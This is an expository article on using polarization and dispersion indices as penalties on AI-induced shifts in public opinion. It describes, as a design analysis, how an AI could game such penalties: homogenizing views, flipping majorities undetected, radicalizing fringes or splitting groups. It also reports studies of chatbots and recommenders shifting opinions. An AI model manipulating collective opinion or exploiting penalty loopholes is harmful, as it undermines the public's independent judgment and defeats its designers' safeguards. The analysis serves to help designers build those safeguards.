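# Polarization, dispersion and diversity indices as penalties on AI-induced opinion shifts

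## Opinion-shift penalties and the distributions they act on

An opinion-shift penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI system's objective to lower the system's score when the opinions of the people it deals with change. The proposal concerns chatbots, recommender systems that choose what appears in a feed, and writing assistants that polish what people post, all of which reach many people at once. Such a system can change the *opinion distribution*, the share of a population at each position on an issue, even when its effect on any one person is small. To penalize that change, the designer needs an *index*, a formula that turns a distribution, or a pair of distributions, into a single number. The many existing indices differ in which changes they measure.

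### Why a designer might want one

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". It mentions a "homogenization of views" as one outcome to avoid. OpenAI's Model Spec, which plays a similar role, asks the company's models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Both documents set rules for conduct in conversation, whereas a penalty would add the same concern to the objective as a quantity, to be weighed against everything else the system is rewarded for.

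Conversations with language models measurably shift individual opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 people in the United States discussed policy questions with language models, and their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for one set of questions and 1.30 points for another. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting shifts after short conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Participants rated this chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one.

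A shift of about one point out of ten is modest for one person, and many such shifts would cancel in the aggregate if they went in different directions. But they can also go the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rewrite people's posts with instructions to keep the meaning. Models from different companies mostly tilted a given topic the same way, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. This can happen without anyone intending it. Similarly, a recommender that maximizes long-run engagement has an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if its designer didn't intend this, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out to penalize that incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

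The opinion shifts in *DeliberationBench* resembled those that earlier deliberative polls had produced. In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens answers questions before and after discussing an issue with balanced information, and many people regard the resulting opinions as better than the original ones. A penalty on every shift would also penalize shifts of this kind.

### The objective and three forms of penalty

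Write the system's objective as

U = R − w · K

where R is the task reward (engagement, user ratings, whatever the system exists to deliver), K is the penalty, and w is a weight of zero or more that fixes how much task reward one unit of penalty is worth. Let P be the current opinion distribution and B the *baseline distribution* against which the designer measures a shift. Let I be an index of a single distribution and d a measure of the distance between two. The penalty can then take three forms:

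- *Level penalty*: K = I(P)
- *Change penalty*: K = |I(P) − I(B)|
- *Distance penalty*: K = d(P, B)

These similar-looking variants can lead a system to behave quite differently. In an invented example, the index measures disagreement and is 0.4 in the baseline, the weight is 10, and the system can choose among three policies.

| Policy | R | I(P) | d(P, B) | U, level | U, change | U, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
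| Leave opinion as it was | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | **3** |
| Turn the majority round | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | **5** | 2 |
| Push people to agree | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **3** | 1 | 2 |

Under the level penalty, the best policy is to push people towards agreement. This reduces the penalty by 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3 units, which outweighs the lower task reward. Subtracting the baseline value would not help, because I(P) − I(B) differs from I(P) only by a constant and so ranks the policies in the same order. The absolute value in the change penalty removes the incentive by penalizing a fall in disagreement as much as an equal rise. But the change penalty compares only the index values of the two distributions, so the system in the table reverses the majority without penalty because disagreement ends up where it started. Only the distance penalty penalizes that policy, since a proper distance is zero only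 when P and B are identical.

The level form is used where reducing disagreement is the declared aim. *PACIFIER* (2026) trains a program to pick people in a social network for moderation. In one version, the program sets the chosen person's internal opinion to neutral and computes where everyone else's opinion then settles. Its reward is the negative of the remaining polarization, scaled by the size of the network, with no task reward. This level penalty suits a tool for depolarizing a network, but it would be a strange safeguard for a general-purpose chatbot because it would give the chatbot a political goal of its own.

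The effect of setting the weight too high depends on the form of the penalty. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with penalties for how they carry out a task, tested a penalty with no task reward. Task success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing was the safe choice. A very heavy change or distance penalty could similarly produce a chatbot that avoids saying anything that might matter to anyone. Under a heavy level penalty, a silent system still incurs w · I(B) for the disagreement that already existed, so it does best by changing people's opinions to reduce that disagreement.

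### Choosing the baseline

Two of the three forms need a baseline, and so does any claim that the AI *caused* a shift. Researchers face the same problem when they try to prevent side effects, which are needless disturbances by AI agents to their surroundings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual approach as defining a baseline state or trajectory, often the one in which the agent takes no action, and penalizing deviations from it.

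The obvious baseline, the distribution of opinions before deployment, would penalize the AI for shifts it did not cause. After a war or a financial crisis, for example, the system could earn reward by persuading people to return to their earlier opinions. Carroll and colleagues warn against systems that actively try to keep users' preferences static. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) raises the general objection to starting-state baselines and describes two alternatives. An *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent never acted. A *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened had the agent not acted at the current step only, which avoids penalizing one action repeatedly.

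For opinions, the choice between the inaction and stepwise baselines matters in practice. Suppose a chatbot corrects a false belief about a vaccine. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty continues for as long as people hold the corrected belief, and the system could reduce it by bringing the error back. Under the stepwise baseline, the system is penalized once for the correction and would be penalized again for undoing it. The drawback of both baselines is that they are counterfactual. A survey can record what people thought last year, but someone has to use a control group or a model to estimate what they would think today without the AI.

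### Opinion scale, bins and invariance

Every index works on numbers that somebody has assigned to opinions. The *opinion scale* is that assignment, including the spacing between positions. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists the common formats: yes or no, the five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the 0–10 scale of the European Social Survey, and the continuous interval from 0 to 1 that many theoretical models use. On a Likert scale, respondents choose a label and the researcher decides which number it gets. Coding the labels as −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 assumes that the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" is as long as the step from "neutral" to "disagree", which may not be true. Some opinions, such as which of several parties a person prefers, have no natural order, so any index that relies on distance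 needs a scale that the data do not supply.

The numbers also reflect only the opinions people express. Starnini and colleagues note that public statements can be more extreme than private views, as in a negotiation, or milder, under pressure to conform. An AI that changed only what people were willing to say in public would therefore still appear to have shifted their opinions.

A *bin* is one of the categories into which a researcher groups opinions before computing an index. Bins can be as fine as the scale or much coarser. The choice of bins can change an index when no one's opinion has changed, and it can hide a change that did occur. Suppose 10 percent of a population is strongly against a proposal and 40 percent is mildly against it, and an AI reverses the two figures. Separate bins for strong and mild opposition show the shift, but a single bin for "against" contains 50 percent of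 the population both before and after.

That is an example of an *invariance*, a change in the distribution that leaves an index the same and so is not penalized by a penalty based on that index. Some invariances come from coarse bins and others from the index's formula. For example, an index that treats the two ends of the scale alike has the same value when the whole distribution flips from one side to the other. Every index of an opinion distribution also stays the same when equal numbers of people swap positions. If a thousand supporters become opponents while a thousand opponents become supporters, every share stays the same and even a distance penalty is zero, although two thousand people have changed their minds.

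Some invariances are acceptable in a penalty. For instance, a designer may not mind if individuals swap opinions. But an invariance that matters little in a survey report can matter much more in a training objective, because the AI system can learn to increase its reward through opinion shifts that leave the index unchanged, and the penalty doesn't limit how large those shifts can be.

### The senses of "polarization"

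Many designers would first try an index of polarization, but the word has many senses. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine in *Understanding Polarization* and call them only a starter set.

| Sense | A population is more polarized when |
|---|---|
| Spread | the most extreme opinions lie further apart |
| Dispersion | people lie further from the average opinion |
| Coverage | opinions occupy less of the scale |
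| Regionalization | more empty stretches separate the occupied ones |
| Community fracturing | it divides into more groups |
| Distinctness | the groups overlap less |
| Group divergence | the groups' average opinions lie further apart |
| Group consensus | members of each group agree more with one another |
| Size parity | the groups are closer to equal in size |

The first four describe the population as a whole. The other five require groups, which a researcher can identify from peaks in the distribution or define by an outside attribute such as party or region. These two methods can give different results for the same data. Bramson and colleagues also show that any one of the nine can rise while another stays the same or falls. In practice, authors often pick one and call it polarization. For example, *SimPol* (Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of political beliefs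 in 23 European countries, calculates the polarization of each belief as its variance, which is a measure of dispersion.

Two senses of polarization can require opposite signs for the same formula in a penalty. Bramson and colleagues suggest the inverse Simpson index, a measure of diversity, for both coverage and size parity. A high value means less polarization when the index is applied to positions on the scale, because many positions are occupied, but more polarization when it is applied to groups, because the groups are similar in size. A designer who took the formula from one use and the sign from the other would train the system to produce the polarization the penalty was meant to prevent.

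A level penalty applies to a population that is polarized, while a change penalty applies to one that is becoming more polarized. The change penalty also penalizes decreases in polarization.

### A running example

We can compare the indices on the same small set of invented distributions. Each person holds one of five positions on a proposal, from 0 (firmly against) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (firmly in favor). Row B gives the baseline percentage of people at each position, and the other rows give the percentages after a possible AI-induced shift.

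| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Mirror M | 5 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Split S | 40 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Collapse C | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

In the baseline, B, opponents outnumber supporters by 50 percent to 20, and most opponents are mildly opposed. M reverses the order of B's percentages, so supporters lead by the same margin and people disagree with one another exactly as much as in B. In S, 70 percent of people hold one of the two extreme positions, up from 15 percent in B, and the neutral share has dropped from 30 percent to 5, but opponents still lead by 50 percent to 45. In C, 90 percent of people are neutral and the rest are split evenly. B, M and S use the same five percentages in different orders, while C uses a different set.

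Which of the three shifts to penalize depends on what the designer fears. If the fear is that an AI system, or whoever controls it, will decide public questions, the penalty should fall on M, the only one of the three in which the majority changes sides. A designer concerned about social conflict would care little about M and would want a large penalty on S. *Polarization by Design* (2025) supports the concern about conflict with an economic model in which cheaper persuasion leads political elites to move opinion faster towards highly polarized distributions.

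Reasonable designers will disagree about C. By the standard of *PACIFIER*, which moves people to neutral on purpose, it is close to complete success. By Anthropic's standard it looks like the homogenization to avoid, and in the coverage sense it even counts as more polarized than B, because both ends of the scale are now empty. C does not require an AI that aims at the middle. In a simulation in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), AI agents argued against the majority view on several topics. They flipped weak majorities, roughly as in M, but mainly turned the supporters of strong majorities neutral, which is a step toward C.

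The percentages don't show how people came to hold their views. If ninety percent of people are neutral, careful argument could have left them unsure, or a chatbot could have worn down their convictions. For that reason, a designer might avoid judging outcomes and penalize all three shifts alike, as departures from what people would otherwise have thought. Some measure still has to set the size of each penalty. If M, S and C bring in the same task reward, the system will choose whichever shift the index penalizes least.

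## Theory: variance and bimodality coefficients

In *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, Lee and Sobel (2024) say that public opinion researchers who study a single issue typically measure polarization with either the variance or Sarle's bimodality coefficient. The variance depends on how far people are from the average opinion. The bimodality coefficient is meant to identify distributions with two separate camps. Both are easy to compute, so they are obvious first candidates for a penalty, but each leaves some large shifts unpenalized. Under a level penalty, each can also reward shifts that few designers would want.

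### Variance

Let pᵢ be the share of people at position xᵢ, and let μ be the mean opinion. Then

variance = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

The variance also equals half the average squared difference between two people picked at random, so it reflects how much a typical pair disagrees. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson make this part of their case for the variance in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996). They expected that more dispersed opinion would make it harder to build and keep a consensus around the center. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.25, when half the population is at each end.

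The baseline B from the running example has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.064. The formula squares distances, so people far from the mean count heavily. The 15 percent at the two ends of the scale account for 53 percent of the variance. In the split distribution S, 70 percent of people are at the ends, and the variance triples to 0.189, about three quarters of the maximum. In the collapse C, nine people in ten are exactly at the mean and contribute nothing. The other tenth are 0.25 away, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.006. The mirror M has the same variance as B, since reversing the scale changes the sign of each distance from the mean and squaring removes the sign.

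So a variance penalty does not detect M, even though the opponents' lead passes to the supporters. The variance also stays the same when everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, because the mean moves with them. Suppose an AI starts from C and moves everyone one position up the scale. Now 90 percent of people are mildly in favor, 5 percent are firmly in favor and 5 percent are neutral. Opinion has gone from balanced to nearly unanimous support, but the variance is still 0.006, so a change penalty is zero and a level penalty is the same as before.

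The variance also does not determine the shape of the distribution. If half the population is at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the variance is 0.0625, against 0.0642 in B. A shift from B to this distribution would eliminate the 30 percent of people who are neutral and leave two equal camps, but with the weight of 10 used earlier, the change penalty would be only about 0.02.

### Tighter camps, lower variance

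The variance can even fall when a population separates into more clearly defined camps. For any division of the population into groups, it splits into two parts:

variance = (variance of the group averages) + (average variance within groups)

with each group weighted by its size. If the members of a group come to agree more closely while the group's average stays put, the first part does not change and the second part shrinks.

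Take a population with a quarter of its people at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance is 0.10. If all the opponents, at 0.1 and 0.3, move to 0.2, their average opinion and the gap between the two sides' averages stay the same, but the variance drops to 0.095. If the supporters then move to 0.8, it drops to 0.09.

In several theories, polarization increases when members of a group move closer together in opinion. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) give a formula for this sense of polarization, called group consensus, in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*. Lee and Sobel make a similar idea one of their five axioms for a polarization index. The index must not fall when people on one side of a chosen center move closer together without changing their side's average. The variance violates this axiom because such movement always lowers it.

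Whether this is a flaw in the variance depends on what the designer is worried about. People within each camp disagree less after the move, so the variance is correct as a measure of average disagreement. But it is a flaw if the designer is worried about conflict between camps, because a level penalty on variance rewards an AI for making each camp more uniform. An AI can also game a change penalty by making each camp more uniform to offset a wider gap between them. In the example, it could gather each camp at a single point and then move the two points from 0.60 to 0.63 apart, which would return the variance to 0.10.

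### Kurtosis as a measure of two camps

DiMaggio and colleagues knew that the variance says little about shape. They argued that people in the middle can often broker between extremes, so conflict becomes more likely when opinions gather around two separate peaks with few people between them. To measure this they added *kurtosis*. The calculation starts by expressing each opinion as a standardized score

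z = (x − μ) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. *Skewness*, which measures lopsidedness, is the average of z³. Kurtosis is the average of z⁴. It equals 3 for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and many programs subtract 3 and report the result as *excess kurtosis*.

Kurtosis is only indirectly connected with two camps. The average of z² is always 1, and kurtosis reflects how widely z² varies around that value. *Severe problems with kurtosis* (Vidmar and Vratanar, 2025) explains that this amounts to the scatter of people around two points, one standard deviation above and below the mean. Two equal camps with nobody between them put everyone on those points, and kurtosis takes its lowest possible value, 1. A few people many standard deviations from the mean raise it sharply.

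This only works when the camps are about the same size. If two camps hold shares p and q of the population, and everyone within a camp agrees, then kurtosis is 1/(pq) − 3. That gives 1 for an even split, 3.25 for 80 to 20 and 8.1 for 90 to 10. An 80-to-20 split therefore has nearly the same kurtosis as a bell curve, even though no one is in the middle. Geneticists have the same problem when they use kurtosis to search for genes with two levels of activity. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* reports that excess kurtosis is close to zero when the samples split 80 to 20, so a search could miss interesting genes. Knapp (2007), in *Bimodality Revisited*, cites an older pair of two-peaked distributions as counterexamples, one with an excess kurtosis of −1.2 and the other with 3.

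Mouw and Sobel (2001), in *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization*, rejected the use of kurtosis for this purpose. They added that two peaks would not necessarily mean polarization, since the peaks might be very close together. DiMaggio and colleagues had already pointed out that kurtosis is the same whatever the gap between the peaks. They used the variance to capture the gap, which is reasonable in a study that reports both numbers, but a penalty based on kurtosis alone would not account for it.

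### Sarle's bimodality coefficient

The statistician Warren Sarle derived a coefficient that corrects kurtosis for unequal camps. It first appeared among the formulas for a clustering procedure in the statistical software SAS. For a whole population it is

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

For a sample of n people, the usual version is

b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where g is the sample skewness and k the sample excess kurtosis. The long term replaces the 3 that excess kurtosis leaves out. It is about 3.09 for 100 people and approaches 3 as the sample grows. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, found several conflicting versions of the formula in circulation and warned that some software returns ordinary kurtosis where the formula needs the excess. Lee and Sobel object to the sample version on principle, because two samples with the same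 skewness and kurtosis get different scores if they differ in size. For an AI system with millions of users the difference is negligible, though estimates of kurtosis are unstable for other reasons.

The population version gives these results for the running example.

| | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 0.064 | 0.45 | 2.69 | 0.45 |
| Mirror M | 0.064 | −0.45 | 2.69 | 0.45 |
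| Split S | 0.189 | 0.12 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Collapse C | 0.006 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

B has one peak and a modest tail towards support, and its coefficient is somewhat higher than the 1/3 of a normal distribution. M reverses the tail, but its coefficient is the same because the formula squares skewness. In S most people are roughly one standard deviation above or below the mean, so kurtosis is low and the coefficient is high. In C the standard deviation is tiny, so the 10 percent who are not neutral are more than three standard deviations from the mean. Kurtosis rises to 10 and the coefficient falls to 0.10.

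Under a change penalty, the two indices differ in how strongly they penalize shift S relative to shift C. The variance changes by 0.125 in S and by 0.058 in C, so the penalty for the split is about twice the penalty for the collapse. The bimodality coefficient changes by 0.37 in S and by 0.35 in C, so the two penalties are almost equal. M receives no penalty under either index.

### Every two-point distribution scores 1

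The squared skewness in the numerator compensates for unequal camps, and when there are exactly two opinions it does so perfectly. Suppose a share p of the population holds one opinion and q = 1 − p holds another. Standardizing removes the units, so we can code the two opinions as 1 and 0. The mean is p and the variance is pq. The averages of the cubed and fourth-power distances from the mean are

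third: pq³ − qp³ = pq(q − p)

fourth: pq⁴ + qp⁴ = pq(1 − 3pq)

Dividing by the matching powers of the standard deviation gives

skewness² + 1 = (q − p)²/(pq) + 1 = (1 − 3pq)/(pq)

kurtosis = pq(1 − 3pq)/(pq)² = (1 − 3pq)/(pq)

The two expressions are identical, so b = 1 for every p. No distribution can have a higher b, because kurtosis is always at least skewness² + 1, an inequality that Knapp traces to Karl Pearson in 1929.

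A population split 99 to 1 therefore gets the highest possible score, with a squared skewness of 97.01 and a kurtosis of 98.01. Most people would call that split a near-consensus, and its variance is low, at 0.0099 even when the two opinions are at opposite ends of the scale. If the last 1 percent adopt the majority opinion, the standard deviation is zero and the coefficient becomes undefined, so a designer would have to assign a value for full agreement.

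Small changes in opinion near consensus can have a disproportionately large effect on the bimodality coefficient. If an AI starts from C and persuades the few mild opponents to become mild supporters, only two opinions remain, and the coefficient rises from 0.10 to 1 even though the variance falls slightly.

### The missing distance

The bimodality coefficient is standardized, so stretching or compressing the opinion scale does not change it. Starnini and colleagues list models that place opinions between 0 and 1 and others that use −1 to 1. The coefficient is the same under both codings, but the variance is four times as large under the second, so a designer who uses the variance has to adjust the penalty weight to match.

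But the coefficient also stays the same when the people themselves move further apart. Two equal camps at 0.45 and 0.55 score 1, and so do two equal camps at 0 and 1, even though the first population is close to neutral and the second is at the extremes, with a hundred times the variance. Lee and Sobel count this as violating another of their axioms, which requires polarization to increase when people move away from the center towards the poles.

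Some outward movements even lower the bimodality coefficient. Suppose half the population is at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and an AI radicalizes half of the opponents, moving them from 0.25 to 0. The variance rises from 0.063 to 0.105, but the bimodality coefficient falls from 1 to 0.82 because there are now three distinct opinions instead of two.

Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, regard it as a strength that Sarle's bimodality coefficient ignores the distance between opinions. They compare six people spread evenly from −1 to 1 with two groups of three at −0.5 and 0.5. The even spread has the larger variance, but the two groups have a coefficient of 1 and the even spread only 0.58, which fits the intuition that polarization is about groups. They also study the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly adopts the average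 opinion of their contacts. In any ordinary connected network, everyone eventually reaches the same opinion, so the variance goes to zero, but the bimodality coefficient settles at a value that depends on the network's structure. When opinions started out random on 100 college friendship networks from Facebook, the coefficient rose in all but five, and its median final value was 0.917.

Musco and colleagues argue that a rising coefficient matches the widespread feeling that society is becoming more polarized, which the variance cannot do in this model. That argument has some force as a claim about perception, but the same result is a serious problem for a penalty. People in the model are converging on a single opinion, and the coefficient rises because the shrinking differences between them fall into two clusters. An AI that encouraged people to listen to their friends would face a growing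 change penalty while disagreement disappeared.

### The 5/9 threshold

Researchers often read a coefficient above 5/9, or about 0.555, as a sign of two peaks. This is the coefficient of a continuous uniform distribution, which has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 9/5 and is treated as the border between one peak and two. SAS's *Miscellaneous Formulas*, the manual page that lists the coefficient, says only that higher values can indicate two or more peaks. It adds that distributions with very heavy tails score low regardless of how many peaks they have.

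Skewed distributions with a single peak often cross the threshold. Knapp compared nine invented histograms of 100 people on an 11-point scale. The one with the highest coefficient, 0.780, had a single tall peak near the top of the scale and a long tail below it. A histogram with an obvious trough in the middle came second, at 0.660. Pfister and colleagues constructed a similar case and showed that adding a second peak to the skewed distribution lowered its coefficient, because the extra peak made it less skewed. An AI that built a broad majority with a tail of dissenters could therefore appear to have split the population in two.

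The coefficient can also miss bimodality in real data. Knapp discusses a survey of American members of the International Reading Association about the No Child Left Behind education law. Of the 1,372 who answered one question, 396 agreed, 357 disagreed, and 285 chose the neutral category between them. The distribution has two peaks, but its coefficient was 0.527, below the 5/9 threshold. Knapp adds that the dip may not mean much, since people who did not want to commit themselves may have handled the neutral option in their own way or skipped the question. A penalty applied only above 5/9 would therefore penalize some unimodal distributions and miss some bimodal ones.

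There are better tests for two peaks, such as the *dip test* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985), which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Its statistic shrinks with the smaller camp, so a 99-to-1 split scores close to zero. Pfister and colleagues cite a comparison that favored the dip test overall but found neither measure perfect, and they suggest using both. Another option is to fit a *mixture model* and check whether two overlapping bell curves fit the data better than one. This tests for two underlying groups, which don't always produce two visible peaks. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into a single peak unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. Replacing Sarle's coefficient with the dip statistic would fix the 99-to-1 problem, but it still wouldn't measure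 how far apart the camps are, since the dip is the same for camps at 0.45 and 0.55 as for camps at 0 and 1.

### The cheapest way to lower each index

Under a level penalty, a system gains by lowering the index. It can lower the variance most for the least persuasion by starting with the people furthest from the mean, because a small move by one person changes the variance in proportion to that person's distance from the mean. In B, the furthest are the 5 percent who are firmly in favor. Persuading them to be only mildly in favor reduces the variance by 18 percent. Softening an equal number of firm opponents reduces it by 11 percent, because opponents outnumber supporters and the mean is closer to them. The penalty therefore gives the system the strongest incentive to moderate the committed members of the smaller side.

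The variance is zero whenever everyone holds the same opinion, whatever that opinion is. Starting from B, moving everyone to neutral takes an average movement of 0.21 per person, and moving everyone to mild opposition takes the same. If mild opponents were slightly more profitable users, the system would earn more by moving everyone to mild opposition, and the penalty would not prevent this.

The easiest way to lower the bimodality coefficient depends on where the camps are. If they are already at 0 and 1, the system has to move people into the middle. With equal numbers left at each end, the coefficient equals the share of people who are not neutral, so lowering it to 0.10 means making 90 percent of the population neutral.

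If the camps are close together, an AI can lower the coefficient by moving only a few people. Take equal camps at 0.45 and 0.55, a population of near-moderates with a coefficient of 1. Suppose an AI pushes 1 percent of the population to each extreme and leaves everyone else alone. Those few people are so far out, relative to the small gap between the camps, that kurtosis rises from 1 to about 23. The coefficient falls to 0.04 even though the variance triples. A level penalty on the bimodality coefficient would therefore reward the AI for creating extremists on both sides, and then for keeping the two fringes equal in size.

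## Theory: Esteban–Ray and other polarization indices

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index that, unlike the variance, accounts for groups and, unlike the bimodality coefficient, accounts for the distance between them. They had incomes in mind, but the index depends only on the size and position of each group, so it works for opinions too. A *group* here is everyone who holds exactly the same position. This definition matters a great deal when the index is used as a penalty.

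### Identification and alienation

In this theory, the antagonism one person feels towards another depends on *alienation*, which grows with the distance between their positions, and *identification*, the tie to people of one's own group. In *Polarization* (2004), Duclos, Esteban and Ray argue that alienated people turn to protest or revolt only if they have others to identify with. They study organized unrest, such as strikes, demonstrations and rebellion, and deliberately leave out lone attackers. A penalty based on this theory would therefore barely change if an AI radicalized a few isolated people.

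Take a person in a group with share pᵢ at position xᵢ. The antagonism this person feels towards someone at xⱼ is

pᵢ^α × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first factor is identification, and α sets how quickly it grows with the size of the person's own group. The second factor is alienation. A share pᵢpⱼ of all pairs of people combines a member of group i with a member of group j, so adding up antagonism over the whole population gives

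I = c Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where c is a positive constant. The exponent is 1 + α because a larger group contains more people and each of them also identifies more strongly. At α = 0 identification drops out, and the index is the average distance between two people picked at random, which is the basis of the Gini coefficient of income inequality.

The power function follows from *Condition H*, which requires that if one population is more polarized than another, it stays so when both grow by the same factor. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, prove that under this condition alone, antagonism must have the form pᵢ^α × f(distance), where f never decreases. This is because multiplying every group's size by the same number must multiply every antagonism by a common factor, whatever the group's size, and powers are the only functions that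 do this without ever decreasing.

With α = 1 and c = 1, the index in the running example is 0.067 for the baseline B, 0.137 for the split S and 0.022 for the collapse C. The maximum is 0.25, for a population divided evenly between the two ends of the scale. In S, the firm opponents and firm supporters contribute 0.4 × 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.3) × 1 = 0.084. In B, the mild opponents and the neutrals contribute the most. They are next to each other on the scale, but they are the two biggest groups.

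The mirror M scores 0.067, the same as B, because reversing the scale changes neither group sizes nor distances. Moving everyone by the same amount also leaves the score unchanged. Duclos and colleagues mention a one-sided version in which people feel alienated only from those above them on the scale. B would then score 0.040 and M 0.027, but the designer would have to decide which side of a debate feels alienated from the other.

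Unlike the variance, the index can rise when opinions within each camp become more uniform. For the earlier population, with a quarter of its people at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the index is 0.088. It rises to 0.15 if the opponents gather at 0.2 and the supporters at 0.8.

### Three axioms and the limit on α

Esteban and Ray justified their formula with three axioms about populations of two or three groups. The notation I(p, q, r; 0, x, y) means the index when groups of size p, q and r hold positions 0, x and y.

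- *Merging*: joining two small, neighboring groups at their midpoint raises the index. In symbols, I(p, q, q; 0, x, y) < I(p, 2q; 0, (x + y)/2) if q is small enough relative to p, and x and y are close enough together.
- *Separation*: if the middle group is nearer to the smaller of the two outer groups, moving it still nearer raises the index. In symbols, I(p, q, r; 0, x, y) < I(p, q, r; 0, x + Δ, y) if p > r, y − x < x < y and 0 < Δ < y − x.
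- *Hollowing out*: moving people from a central group to two equal outer groups, half to each, raises the index. In symbols, I(p, q, p; 0, x, 2x) < I(p + Δ, q − 2Δ, p + Δ; 0, x, 2x) if 0 < Δ < q/2.

The merging axiom requires α to be greater than zero. When two groups of size q merge at a distance of about x from the large group of size p, the gain in identification adds roughly 2pq^(1+α)(2^α − 1)x to the index, a term that is zero at α = 0. The separation axiom requires the index to rise when the middle group moves away from more people than it moves towards.

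The hollowing-out axiom sets an upper limit on α. If α is too large, a big central group contributes so much identification that shrinking it lowers the index, even when the people who leave it move to the extremes. Suppose the shares of a population at the low end, middle and high end of the scale change from 20, 60 and 20 percent to 25, 50 and 25 percent. The index rises from 0.112 to 0.125 at α = 1, but falls from 0.051 to 0.047 at α = 2. The highest α that never produces such a fall, calculated numerically, is about 1.6. Esteban and Ray's theorem is that, within their model, only the formula above with α between 0 and this limit satisfies Condition H and all three axioms. Their wording of the merging axiom did not quite support the theorem, and Yoko Kawada and colleagues corrected the wording in 2018.

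### Splitting groups to lower the index

If joining two neighboring groups raises the index, as the merging axiom requires, then splitting a group into two neighboring halves lowers it. An AI facing a penalty on the level of the index can therefore reduce its penalty by splitting groups in this way.

The two camps at 0.2 and 0.8 have an index of 0.15. Suppose an AI persuades half of each camp to move up the scale by 0.01. The camps' average opinions are still 0.6 apart, and no survey respondent would notice the difference. But the population now has four groups of 25 percent instead of two of 50 percent, and the index drops to 0.076. To get the same reduction by bringing the camps together, the AI would have to halve the gap between them, which takes about thirty times as much movement per person. In general, splitting every group into k equal, very closely spaced fragments divides the index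 by about k^α.

Coarser splits have a similar effect. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, start with a quarter of the population at each end and half in the center. A fifth of the population then leaves the center, half of it moving to 0.4 and half to 0.6. The two outer camps stay where they are and everyone who moves gets closer to one of them, so the variance rises slightly. On a scale where an even split between the ends scores 1, the paper reports that the Esteban–Ray index at α = 0.8 falls from about 0.53 to 0.44 (the formula gives 0.54 and 0.43). The average distance between people at the ends and everyone else is 0.5 before and after, so their contribution is constant and the whole fall comes from the loss of identification in the center.

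Esteban and Ray defend this behavior in *Comparing Polarization Measures* (2010). They describe a population of two groups whose members gradually leave for more extreme positions on either side. This at first splits the society into four groups, and they suggest that such fragmentation may reduce tension by weakening deep divisions. They cite the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who argued that in a society with only a few large groups, the center has little room to satisfy one without antagonizing another. Polarization should therefore be able to fall at first and rise only once the outer groups have become large.

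The Esteban–Ray index can fall when people move to the extremes. With half the population at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the index is 0.125 at α = 1. If half of each camp moves to the nearest extreme (0 or 1), it falls to 0.109. If the rest follow, it rises to 0.25.

This defense is reasonable for religious or ethnic groups, which may have separate identities and leaders, but much weaker for points on an opinion scale. Someone at 0.20 has no reason to stop identifying with someone at 0.21, and a mild opponent of a policy may regard a firm opponent as an ally. If the index is used as a penalty, the fall from 0.125 to 0.109 means an AI would improve its score by radicalizing half the population, if it stopped there.

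### Other ways to measure alienation

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol re-examined the axioms in November 2025 and found that they allow many more indices than Esteban and Ray thought. The original proof treats people as infinitely divisible, so a group can be smaller than one person. The two groups that merge in the merging axiom can therefore be vanishingly small. Their gain in identification is then negligible next to the large group's identification, so the axiom can hold only if alienation does not grow at an increasing rate with distance. The separation axiom requires that it does not grow at a decreasing rate, so alienation must be linear in distance.

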